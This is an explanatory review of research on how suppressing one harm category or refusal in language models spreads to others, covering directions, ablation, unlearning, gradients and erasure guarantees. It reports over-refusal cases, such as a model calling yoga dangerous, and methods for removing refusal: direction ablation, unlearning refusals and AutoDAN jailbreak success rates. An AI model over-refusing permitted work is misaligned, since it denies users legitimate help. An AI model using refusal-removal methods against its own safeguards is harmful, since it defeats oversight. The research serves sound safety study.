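# Does Suppressing One Harmful Concept Affect Others? Evidence from Concept Erasure, Refusal Directions and Unlearning

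## What it means for suppression to spread between harmful concepts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have found ways to strengthen or weaken this behaviour for one subject at a time. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained a small Mistral model to stop refusing requests about physical danger, and its refusal rate on them fell from 94% to 37%. Its refusal rate on cybersecurity requests, which the training did not target, fell just as far, from 67% to 10%. How much does suppressing one harmful concept in a model affect the others, and why?

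A harm category is a labelled group of harmful requests or images, such as malware, hate speech or self-harm. The target category is the one an intervention aims at, and spillover is any change the intervention causes in another category. Spillover matters because developers want to adjust categories separately. For example, a hospital might want its chatbot to give medical advice, which can be harmful coming from a general chatbot, but still refuse other harmful requests. Spillover can also be welcome. If suppressing help with malware also suppressed hate speech, a developer would gain some safety without a separate intervention.

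### Activations, directions and cosine similarity

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Image generators compute similar lists for regions of a picture. The small research models trained from scratch in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) use 1,024 numbers per token, and larger models use several thousand.

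Researchers usually find a concept's direction by averaging the activations over prompts that contain the concept and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the averages were (1, 1, 0) for harmless prompts, (3, 1, 2) for malware prompts and (1, 3, 2) for hate-speech prompts. Subtracting the harmless average gives a malware direction of (2, 0, 2) and a hate-speech direction of (0, 2, 2).

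Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. One multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\frac{2 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{8} \cdot \sqrt{8}} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.5$$

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite. A cosine of 0.5 is unremarkable when each direction is a list of three numbers, but large when each is a list of 1,024, because two random directions would then typically have a cosine of about 0.03 or −0.03.

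The value in the toy example is also realistic. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Google's Gemma-2-9B, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though several pairs were close to perpendicular. Some of that similarity may arise because they subtracted the same harmless-prompt average for most categories, so anything unusual about those prompts ended up in all the resulting directions.

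### Four ways to suppress a concept

The most direct method removes a direction from the activations while the model runs. If $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one, each activation $x$ becomes $x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$, which leaves nothing along $\hat{r}$. Researchers call this ablation, and they call adding a direction steering. In the toy example, ablating the malware direction also changes the hate-speech direction from (0, 2, 2) to (−1, 2, 1), making it about 13% shorter. That doesn't mean the model will write less hate speech. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ablated a direction for refusal in 13 chat models and got them to answer harmful requests. Adding the same kind of direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga,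 saying yoga could be dangerous.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, by showing it examples of good answers. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a model that would help with almost anything. When asked whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store, it began weighing traffic and security cameras. A second model, working from a written code of ethics, criticised this answer and rewrote it as a refusal. The researchers then trained the first model on the question and the rewritten answer, using 500 such safety examples and 500 ordinary helpful ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares training for outright refusal with training a model to give a safe answer where one exists. Models trained the second way were at least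 as safe across harm categories and gave more helpful answers.

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove specific knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. It needs a forget set of material to lose and usually a retain set of material to keep. Wybitul and colleagues used Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set and unrelated subjects such as history and geography as the retain set. One of their methods trains the model to predict biology text badly while still predicting the retain set well. Medicine, chemistry and earth science are close to biology but were in neither set, and unlearning damaged the model's performance on them more than on the retained subjects. Mushtaq and colleagues used a model's own refusals as the forget set, so the model lost its tendency to refuse.

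Concept erasure in an image generator edits the model to stop it from drawing a chosen thing. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) uses horses as an example. After narrow erasure, the model no longer draws a horse when the prompt contains the word "horse", but it still draws one when the prompt mentions only a jockey, a saddle or a racetrack, because it has learned horses together with their surroundings. Stronger erasure does more damage to the concepts the model associates with horses, and the damage increases with the strength of the association.

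### Suppressing harmful output and suppressing refusal

Some of these interventions suppress harmful output and others suppress refusal. People describe both as changes to a model's safety, but spillover from the first makes other harmful output less likely, while spillover from the second makes it more likely.

| What the intervention suppresses | Possible effect on other harm categories | Possible effect on harmless requests |
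|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Fewer harmful answers | More refusals, or worse answers |
| Refusal | More harmful answers | Fewer mistaken refusals |

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, give an example of the top row. They pruned a model by setting to zero the weights that contributed most to harmful answers and little to ordinary tasks. Pruning weights identified from malware answers alone reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models also became more cautious in general and refused more harmless questions about financial advice. The Mistral model from the opening belongs in the bottom row, as does a Qwen model that Mushtaq and colleagues treated in the same way. The Qwen model's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 51.5% to 10.5%.

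A refusal rate alone can't distinguish a safer model from one that has only become more prone to refuse. The usual method of finding a direction is ambiguous too. Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, but the same subtraction could be used to look for a harm direction. The result depends heavily on where in the text the activations are read. Arditi and colleagues read them just after the user's instruction ends, when the model is about to answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) takes a harm direction from the instruction itself, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS its cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.16.

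Pruning experiments also suggest that refusing and producing harmful answers depend on different weights. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind refusal, the model could still produce harmful answers, and when they pruned the weights behind harmful answers, it could still refuse. An experiment on "the harm direction" might therefore have changed either ability, and one has to check which.

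### Near and distant categories

Two categories are near when a request can easily belong to both, as with harassment and threats of violence, and distant when few requests would, as with malware and hate speech. Spillover between near categories is unsurprising, because some of the requests used to test the second category will resemble those used to suppress the first. We would learn more about how the model works from spillover between distant categories.

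It is hard to define how far apart two harmful concepts are, because one prompt can involve both. Orgad and colleagues give the example "write malware that steals personal data", which fits both the malware and privacy violation categories. They had another model tag every prompt with all the categories it fitted. For each pair of categories, they removed the prompts that fitted both, checked the rest by hand, and went ahead only if at least 50 prompts were left for pruning.

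Other studies filter less strictly. Mushtaq and colleagues asked a language model to put each prompt into exactly one category, so a request for data-stealing malware would be labelled as cybersecurity or privacy, but not both. Their category definitions also overlap, since one includes physical safety and another includes violence. Some of the spread they measured may come from mixed prompts, but it's hard to say how much. Del Pinal and colleagues did filter for overlap, removing anything about weapons from their harassment examples before they tested on chemical and biological harm. But one of the test prompts in that category is a question about where to buy party drugs, which another benchmark could just as well put under illegal activities.

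There is no standard list of harm categories. *PsychoSafe* (2026) draws on 16 safety benchmarks and notes that existing benchmarks differ substantially in how they define harmful content. It merges their categories by computing an embedding for each (a vector representing a text's meaning) and grouping those that lie close together. This gives a consistent measure of distance, but the distances depend on the text encoder that produced the embeddings, and the model under test may place the same subjects closer together or further apart.

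Here, nearness between categories is best judged by subject matter rather than by cosines between the tested model's own directions. If "near" already meant "close together in the model's activations", the finding that near categories change most couldn't be separated from the claim that internal overlap causes the change.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

To say that suppression spreads because harmful concepts overlap inside a model is to make three claims:

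- The model's behaviour in the non-target category really changes.
- The target and non-target categories share representations in the model, and this sharing causes the change.
- The detector, meaning whatever decides that an answer is harmful or is a refusal, did not create the change.

Behaviour can change without any overlap between harms. *Position* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only on aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers to general questions, 54 (5.9%) scored as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment by other researchers that fine-tuned on deliberately bad code. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions made models considerably more likely to give harmful answers. Almost any training seems able to weaken safety behaviour somewhat. A study that trains on one harm and finds changes in another therefore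 needs a comparison run on harmless data before the changes can be attributed to the harmful data.

Concepts can also overlap without the overlap causing spillover. Mushtaq and colleagues compared the categories inside the Mistral model before unlearning anything. Cybersecurity was most similar to physical safety, while physical safety was similar to nearly everything, and the later spillover followed the same pattern. This is suggestive, but it is a correlation across seven categories, and the similarity might reflect how mixed the prompts were. Geometry can also fail to predict behaviour. Joad and colleagues found distinct refusal directions, but steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way.

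Better evidence about cause requires varying the overlap while holding other things fixed. Wybitul and colleagues did this for biology. They trained six models on the same text with a method that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees, then ran the same three unlearning methods on all six. For equal forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge they were meant to keep as the least separated one did under two of the methods. Under the third, the gap was small and the margins of error overlapped. They acknowledge that their training method might have changed something besides the overlap. Biology is also a body of knowledge rather than a harm category, so the result may not carry over to refusals or hate speech.

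The detector needs to be checked separately, because an intervention can change the style of a model's answers as well as their content. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions until it answered harmful requests with single letters, and a standard safety classifier marked many of those letters as unsafe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) guards against this kind of error by counting a change as misalignment only if it reflects different behaviour rather than lost ability.

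A detector that works on the target category may also fail on the others. The judge that Mushtaq and colleagues used for cybersecurity often missed refusals on bias questions, because a good answer there tends to explain that the facts don't settle the matter, without saying "I can't help with that". For those questions, they switched to asking whether the answer was biased or toxic. This was a sensible fix, but their refusal scores for bias and cybersecurity therefore measure different things.

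## How suppression could spread, and what each mechanism predicts

Suppose a model refuses fewer malware requests after an intervention on hate speech. The directions for the two categories may overlap, so removing one removes part of the other. Training on hate speech may have changed weights that the model also uses to handle malware requests. Both categories may feed into a single decision about whether to refuse. The intervention may have damaged the model generally, or the detector may have miscounted refusals. These explanations call for different remedies, and each predicts a different pattern of changes across categories.

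### Overlapping directions

Let $u$ be the malware direction and $w$ the hate-speech direction, both of length one, with a cosine of $c$ between them. Take a hate-speech prompt whose activation is $10w$. Its reading along $w$, meaning the dot product $x \cdot w$, is 10. Ablating $u$ gives

$$x' = 10w - 10c\,u, \qquad x' \cdot w = 10(1 - c^2)$$

Ablation lowers the reading to 7.5 if $c$ is 0.5, but only to 9.6 if $c$ is 0.2. (The 13% drop in the earlier toy example, also for a cosine of 0.5, was in the vector's length, which shrinks less than the reading does.) Steering by adding $10u$ instead changes the reading by $10c$, which is 5 if $c$ is 0.5 and 2 if $c$ is 0.2. Directions that overlap slightly should therefore interfere much more under steering than under ablation. Adding $u$ raises the reading along $w$ if $c$ is positive and lowers it if $c$ is negative, whereas ablation lowers it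 in both cases.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Ablation would lower the reading from 10 to 9.998, and steering would shift it by 0.16. So overlap predicts almost no spillover between concepts that a model represents independently. Chance overlap is higher between a direction and a region of activation space. For a region with $k$ dimensions out of $d$, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* estimates this overlap as $\sqrt{k/d}$, or about 0.04 for the region of moral concepts it studies. The harm direction in GPT-OSS overlaps with that region by 0.18, which is well above chance but still small.

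Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested the steering prediction on everyday words. They built 32 directions from antonyms, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, and asked Llama models which of two opposites better fitted each of 360 words. Shifting the activation for "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, should also make the model more likely to call it soft. Across pairs of directions, the size and sign of these side effects followed the cosine between the two directions. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one, but the intended effects were too, so the larger model may just be harder to steer.

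An earlier study, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), found the same pattern in token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter a model. Many cosines were below 0.05, and many were between 0.1 and 0.3. The most closely aligned pairs showed side effects of about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. Neither study tested refusals, and both used steering rather than ablation. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, ablating one would leave 91% of the reading on the other.

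Cosine similarity is symmetric, so ablating the malware direction should weaken the hate-speech reading by the same fraction as ablating the hate-speech direction weakens the malware reading. Refusal rates could still change unequally. If the model refuses malware requests by a wide margin and hate-speech requests by a narrow one, equal shifts in the readings might change only the refusal rate for hate speech.

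Larger asymmetries can arise if concepts occupy regions of different sizes. If physical danger occupied five perpendicular directions and malware occupied one of them, removing all five would erase malware completely, but removing malware's direction would leave the other four intact. Almost entirely one-way spillover would therefore be evidence against an explanation based on single directions, but not against overlap in general.

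A cosine of zero doesn't guarantee that two directions are independent. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 harm categories and a general harm direction from all of them pooled. They then removed the general harm component from each category's direction, which left a residual perpendicular to general harm at that layer. When they added these residuals to the activations of harmless prompts at one layer, activations in later layers usually moved towards general harm, and moved further than when they added random perpendicular directions. Later layers seem able to turn one direction into another, so a cosine from a single layer may miss some of the spillover.

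### Why unrelated concepts might overlap

A feature is any property of the input that a model represents, such as "this is about horses". A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs to represent many more features than that. Superposition is the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

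In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Overlap does little harm when features are rare, because they are seldom present together and the network can filter out small amounts of interference.

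In these arrangements, suppressing one feature would also affect others. Opposite features have a cosine of −1, so ablating one erases the other completely, and steering away from one steers towards the other. In the pentagon, each feature has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Real models have far more dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so lack of room alone needn't produce large cosines.

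Which concepts overlap depends on how often they occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that in toy models, features overlap mainly when they rarely appear at the same time. If the same holds for harmful concepts, two unrelated harms could share a direction because almost no text contains both. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that features that occur together also overlapped in its networks, in a way that helped to reconstruct them. Related features formed clusters.

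*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental from structural interference. Incidental overlap would produce spillover of either sign with no obvious relation to subject matter, while structural overlap would produce it mostly between harms that people write about together. The two are hard to tell apart from a single pair of categories, so an experiment needs many pairs.

### What linear erasure guarantees

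Some concept erasure methods refine ablation so that it provably removes a concept, in a limited sense. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. After LEACE is applied, no such classifier can detect the concept better than one that gives every example the same answer. The paper proves that this is true if and only if examples with and without the concept have the same average activation.

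Ablating a difference between averages already achieves this. In the earlier toy example, the malware average was (3, 1, 2) and the harmless average (1, 1, 0). After ablating the malware direction, both become (0.5, 1, −0.5). LEACE reaches the same goal while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $W$ rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ picks out the part associated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the formula reduces to simple ablation when activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction.

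The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear functions, and the rest of a language model is nonlinear. If harmless prompts all had a reading of 0 and malware prompts had readings of −3 or 3 in equal numbers, both groups would average 0. A linear classifier would fail, but squaring the readings would separate the groups perfectly. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. Editing one layer changes the activations that later layers compute, so *LEACE* fits its erasers one layer at a time, each on the output of layers already edited.

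LEACE does not guarantee that other concepts will be unaffected either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that preserving one yes-or-no label while erasing another can be impossible when the two are associated. Linearly erasing one label must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased label readable among examples that have the same value for the other.

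They illustrate this with chest X-rays, aiming to hide whether a patient has a chest tube while still detecting a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Suppose a classifier ranks a collapsed lung above a healthy one 90% of the time when both patients have tubes or neither does. In an idealised version of their model, erasing the tube information reduces that rate to about 62% when only the patient with the collapsed lung has a tube. On real X-rays, LEACE made the diagnosis less accurate, and tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

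Mixed prompts could cause the same problem with harm categories. If most of the malware prompts also involve stolen data, erasing the malware direction will also weaken the model's representation of privacy violation, even if the model represents the two concepts separately. To avoid this problem, He and colleagues erase only the differences that remain among examples with the same diagnosis. For harms, this would mean comparing malware prompts with non-malware prompts that have the same privacy label.

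### Shared gradients

Fine-tuning and unlearning change a model's weights, and spillover can then occur without any overlap between concept directions. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. For a single small training step on example A, the change in the loss on example B is approximately

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \; g_A \cdot g_B$$

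The loss measures how far the model is from giving a chosen answer, $\eta$ is the step size, and each gradient $g$ lists how the loss would change with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on A also lowers the loss on B.

For a single linear layer, the dot product splits into two factors:

$$g_A \cdot g_B = (x_A \cdot x_B)\,(e_A \cdot e_B)$$

Here $x$ is the activation entering the layer, and $e$ is the output error, which is the probabilities the model gives each possible next word minus the probabilities it should give. The first factor depends on the whole activation, not only on the part that marks the prompt as harmful. In the toy example, the average malware activation has a dot product of 14 with itself, 10 with the hate-speech average and 4 with the harmless average. If the output errors are the same, a step that teaches the model to refuse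 the malware prompt has 71% as much effect on the hate-speech prompt and 29% as much on the harmless one. The effect on the hate-speech prompt is this large, even though the harm directions have a cosine of only 0.5, because the activations also share whatever is common to all prompts.

The second factor explains why refusals in particular may spread. Suppose a model opens its answers to both a malware request and a hate-speech request with "Sure" 80% of the time, "Sorry" 10% and "Unfortunately" 10%. If the desired opening is "Sorry" for both, each error is (0.8, −0.9, 0.1), and their dot product is 1.46. If the desired opening for hate speech is "Unfortunately" instead, its error is (0.8, 0.1, −0.9), and the dot product falls to 0.46. Some spread remains because training on either request makes "Sure" less likely.

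In practice, refusals do share wording. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines refusals in nine harm categories, and the word that makes the refusal explicit is always "cannot" or the first part of "can't" or "don't". Yet a simple linear readout of the activation at the end of the prompt can still identify which kind of harm a request involves. So inputs that the model represents quite differently can share nearly the same output error.

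Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, applied the gradient account to over-refusal. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse most harmful requests, but also refused more than 20% of harmless ones that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes had similar gradients throughout training. The smallest model's probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

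They then reduced the overlap by training the models, before teaching refusals, to represent harmful prompts and look-alikes differently. Over-refusal fell, and the models still refused harmful requests. This is better evidence than a correlation that overlap causes over-refusal, although the look-alikes used in this training came from one of the five benchmarks that measured over-refusal. The experiment also concerns prompts that look alike, and prompts about malware usually don't resemble prompts about hate speech.

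Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), likewise finds that gradient similarity between examples stays fairly stable during training. Measuring it before training might therefore help predict which categories will change.

Training can also change how the model represents the concepts themselves. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) derive that when one training step updates two concepts in the same layer, each concept's update includes some of the other's gradient, in proportion to the overlap between the activations that produce the two concepts. In their example, learning about one person disturbs what the model stores about another person with a similar name. Concept directions measured before fine-tuning may therefore be inaccurate afterwards.

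The gradient account predicts symmetric spillover for one small step, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a theorem to this effect. The symmetry can fail over a longer run. For instance, a model that already refuses hate speech almost every time has little left to learn about refusing it, but may still have much to learn about refusing malware requests.

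The account also suggests that suppression should spread less when training penalises the exact text of harmful answers than when it teaches refusals, because answers in different categories, such as computer viruses and racist jokes, have few words in common. Giving each category its own style of refusal should also reduce the spread between categories.

### A shared gate

Refusals might spread for the simpler reason that a model could detect malware, hate speech and self-harm separately but combine the signals into one decision to refuse. This shared-gate hypothesis goes back to Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls refusals of many kinds of harmful request. If the hypothesis is right, anything that changes this shared decision would change refusals in every category.

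For example, suppose a model adds up its harm signals and refuses when the total is above 3. A malware request scores 6 and a hate-speech request scores 4. An intervention based only on malware prompts lowers every total by 2, so the model still refuses the malware request, now at 4, but answers the hate-speech request, now at 2. This hypothesis predicts that the categories the model only just refuses will change most, however little they resemble the target.

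*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) presents evidence that detecting harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps. In the multilingual model it examines, harm directions from different languages have cosines of about 0.90 to 0.95 with each other. But the change in activations that comes with a refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at any layer, and it is largest in the late layers.

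Specific signals also feed into the refusal direction. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traces the refusal direction back to earlier layers for a prompt about hugging and finds that the most influential feature is one for sexual content. Park and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since different category residuals push later layers towards the same general harm direction.

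The gate may also handle refusals that have nothing to do with harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Both kinds share a commitment to refuse, and features specific to each appear only in the final layers. If one gate handles both, weakening safety refusals might also make a model more likely to attempt questions it can't answer correctly.

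But models differ in what the refusal gate depends on. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, refusal depends on a harm signal in two of the four models, though only one of these results is causal. It depends on broader moral content in the third model, and the fourth is unclear. A model may also have more than one gate. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that each control refusal, and showed that even perpendicular directions can affect one another.

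A change to the gate should leave the model's internal harm signals intact, and refusals of borderline harmless requests should rise or fall with refusals of harmful ones. The model should still be able to write malware or hate speech. Mushtaq and colleagues' Mistral model fits this pattern in one respect, since its refusals fell as much in cybersecurity as in the target category. Shared gradients could also explain this result, because the training changed weights and the refusals probably had similar wording.

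### General drift and detector error

Almost any intervention disturbs a model somewhat, whatever its target. *LEACE* shows how to measure this. The experiment removes information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models and checks how well they still predict text. As a control, it removes a random region with the same number of dimensions. For LLaMA 7B, prediction error in bits per byte of text was:

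| What the experiment removed | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 |
| A random region | 0.69 |
| Parts of speech, with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Parts of speech, with an older method called SAL | 3.24 |

The random edit did no measurable damage, so the increase under LEACE comes from what it removed rather than from the act of editing. SAL removed the same concept but did far more damage. Using SAL alone would have made the model seem to rely on parts of speech much more than it does. Similarly, if two methods of suppressing malware cause very different amounts of spillover into hate speech, at least some of the difference must come from the methods. The random edit did, however, cause damage in Pythia 160M, the smallest model in the experiment, where it raised the error from 0.90 to 0.99.

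Drift should affect harmless tasks as well as harm categories, and changing the target concept should make little difference. But safety behaviour may be more fragile than other abilities, as Orgad and colleagues' result with ordinary fine-tuning suggests. A model could therefore keep its scores in mathematics and reading while its refusals deteriorate in every harm category, so good scores on harmless tasks don't rule out drift. Comparing the model with one given an equally large random edit, or equally long training on harmless data, is more informative.

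If apparent spillover comes from detector error, it should disappear, or at least change, when a different detector scores the same answers. Agreement between two detectors is evidence against detector error only if they tend to make different errors. Two phrase lists that both look for "I can't", for example, would miss the same refusals.

Internal probes can also mislead. As He and colleagues point out, LEACE guarantees that a linear probe trained on the data used to fit it will score exactly at chance. That score doesn't show whether the concept can still be recovered from new examples or by nonlinear methods. A researcher might therefore wrongly conclude that the target concept is gone and that only the non-target category has changed.

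### Telling the mechanisms apart

These mechanisms can operate together. For instance, fine-tuning could change a shared gate through shared gradients while also causing some drift. The most useful experiments are those where the mechanisms predict different results.

| Mechanism | Categories that change most | Effect of swapping target and non-target | Harmless requests and tasks | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
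| Overlapping directions | Those with the highest cosine with the target | Similar change in readings, unless the concepts occupy regions of different sizes | Little change unless they overlap with the target too | Compare pairs with different cosines; effects should grow with $c$ under steering and $c^2$ under ablation |
| Shared gradients | Those with similar activations and similarly worded answers | Similar change after one small step, but not always after long training | Requests that resemble the target change in the same direction | Vary the wording of the trained answers |
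| Shared gate | Those that the model only just refuses, whatever their subject | Same categories change, whichever is the target | Borderline requests change in the same direction; other skills stay intact | Check whether internal harm signals survive when refusals change |
| General drift | Whichever behaviours are most fragile | Same categories change, whichever is the target | Ordinary tasks often get worse | Apply a random edit of equal size, or train equally long on harmless data |
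| Detector error | Those on which the detector is least reliable | Depends on the detector's errors in each category | May appear to change | Score the same answers with a different kind of detector |

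## How harm categories are arranged inside language models

If overlapping directions cause spillover, the cosines between the directions for different harm categories should predict where suppression spreads. Researchers have measured these cosines and related quantities in several models, with very different results. In one study, 55 kinds of harm share almost the same direction, while in another, two ways of measuring a general harm direction give results about 73° apart. The results depend heavily on which prompts the researchers compare and where in the text they read the activations.

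### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's activations for 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and data theft. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each kind of harm, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads activations, and used its weights as the direction. They trained each probe on its own ten harmful prompts and on ten harmless prompts shared by all 55. The probes classified about 90% of held-out examples correctly, but only 65% of harmful requests and maths questions from other datasets.

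They then asked how many separate directions the 55 lists of weights really contain. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that captures as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share, here 95%:

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{55}} \ge 0.95$$

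Here $s_k$ is the amount that the $k$-th direction captures, and the effective rank $K$ is the smallest number that satisfies the inequality. If the 55 vectors were perpendicular and equally long, $K$ would be 53. In Llama, $K$ was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. Qwen2-7B showed a similar pattern, but only at thresholds below 95%.

If $n$ equally long vectors all have the same cosine $c$ with each other, the first direction captures a share of $(1 + (n-1)c)/n$. For 55 vectors and a share of 95%, $c$ is about 0.95, far above the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found between refusal directions in Gemma. At a cosine of 0.95, ablating the malware direction would leave only about 10% of the reading for hate speech. With this geometry, removing one harm should therefore remove nearly all of them.

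Shah and colleagues tested something close to this by ablating either the dominant direction or all 55 directions. They gave Llama 100 harmful requests and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judge the answers. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| What they ablated in Llama | Safe answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 55% |
| The dominant direction | 91% | 60% |
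| All 55 directions | 91% | 51% |

Safety changed by only two answers out of 100, probably because ablation left most of the information about harm in place. After each probe's direction was removed, new probes trained on what remained were still about 87% accurate.

Steering had a larger effect. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the dominant direction nearly eliminated unsafe answers to the 100 requests, with a loss of MMLU accuracy that Shah and colleagues describe as minor. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that keeps rewriting a harmful prompt until the model complies, from 94% to 50% on Llama. On Qwen, the attack succeeded every time with or without steering. The successful probes used the output of each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens. Steering with probes on the residual stream, the running total that all layers add to, brought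 no consistent improvement.

It's also unclear what the steering did. If the dominant direction encoded the model's recognition that a request is harmful, subtracting it should have made refusals less likely and answers less safe. Perhaps the direction also affects the content of the answer, or perhaps any shift of that size disrupts harmful answers. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would help distinguish these possibilities.

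The directions also did not group by subject. Shah and colleagues clustered the 55 directions and compared the clusters with the dataset's 11 broader categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average score was 0.0003 and the highest score for any layer was 0.07. The study therefore provides no evidence that related harms have closer directions, although ten prompts per harm may be too few to detect this.

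Some of the probes may not have been detecting harm. "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman" were among the words that most strongly triggered both the weapons probe at one layer and the data-theft probe at a later layer. Both probes may have been responding to the style of news reports. The word "threat" scored 0.85 out of 1 for harmfulness in a sentence about an approaching thunderstorm.

### The shared-baseline problem

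The ten harmless prompts could also have made the directions look more alike than they are. Let $a$, $b$ and $h$ be the average activations for malware, hate-speech and harmless prompts. Suppose they are mutually perpendicular and all have length $L$, so that the two harm categories have nothing in common. Subtracting the harmless average from both gives

$$(a - h)\cdot(b - h) = a \cdot b - a \cdot h - b \cdot h + h \cdot h = L^2$$

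Each difference has length $\sqrt{2}\,L$, so the cosine between them is $L^2 / (2L^2)$, or 0.5. Two unrelated categories seem to overlap substantially because both directions contain $-h$.

Averages in a real model aren't perpendicular, because all text has a lot in common. But the subtraction cancels whatever all three averages share, so the calculation still applies to the parts that differ.

Now suppose that malware and hate speech also share a real harm component $g$, perpendicular to everything else. The cosine becomes

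$$\frac{|g|^2 + |h|^2}{L^2 + |g|^2 + |h|^2}$$

The cosine is 0.5 if the shared harm component has length $L$ and the harmless prompts have no peculiarities, but also if there is no shared harm component and the harmless prompts' peculiarities have length $L$. The cosine depends only on the sum of the two, so a researcher can't tell from it which is responsible.

The problem can arise even if the sets of prompts don't really differ. If we randomly divide similar prompts into three equal groups and label one harmless, each group's average differs from the true average by a random error. In thousands of dimensions, the three errors will usually be close to perpendicular and about equally long, so the cosine between the directions from the harmless average to the other two will again be about 0.5. For directions that share a baseline, 0.5 is therefore a more sensible chance level than 0, and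 the typical values that Joad and colleagues found are around 0.5.

A shared baseline is less likely to fully explain a cosine of 0.95, because $h$ would have to be more than four times as long as $L$ if the harmful prompts had no component in common. The formula is only a rough guide here, since trained probes differ from differences between averages. But the common component might not be harm. All 55 sets of harmful prompts came from one dataset and may share a style that the harmless prompts lack.

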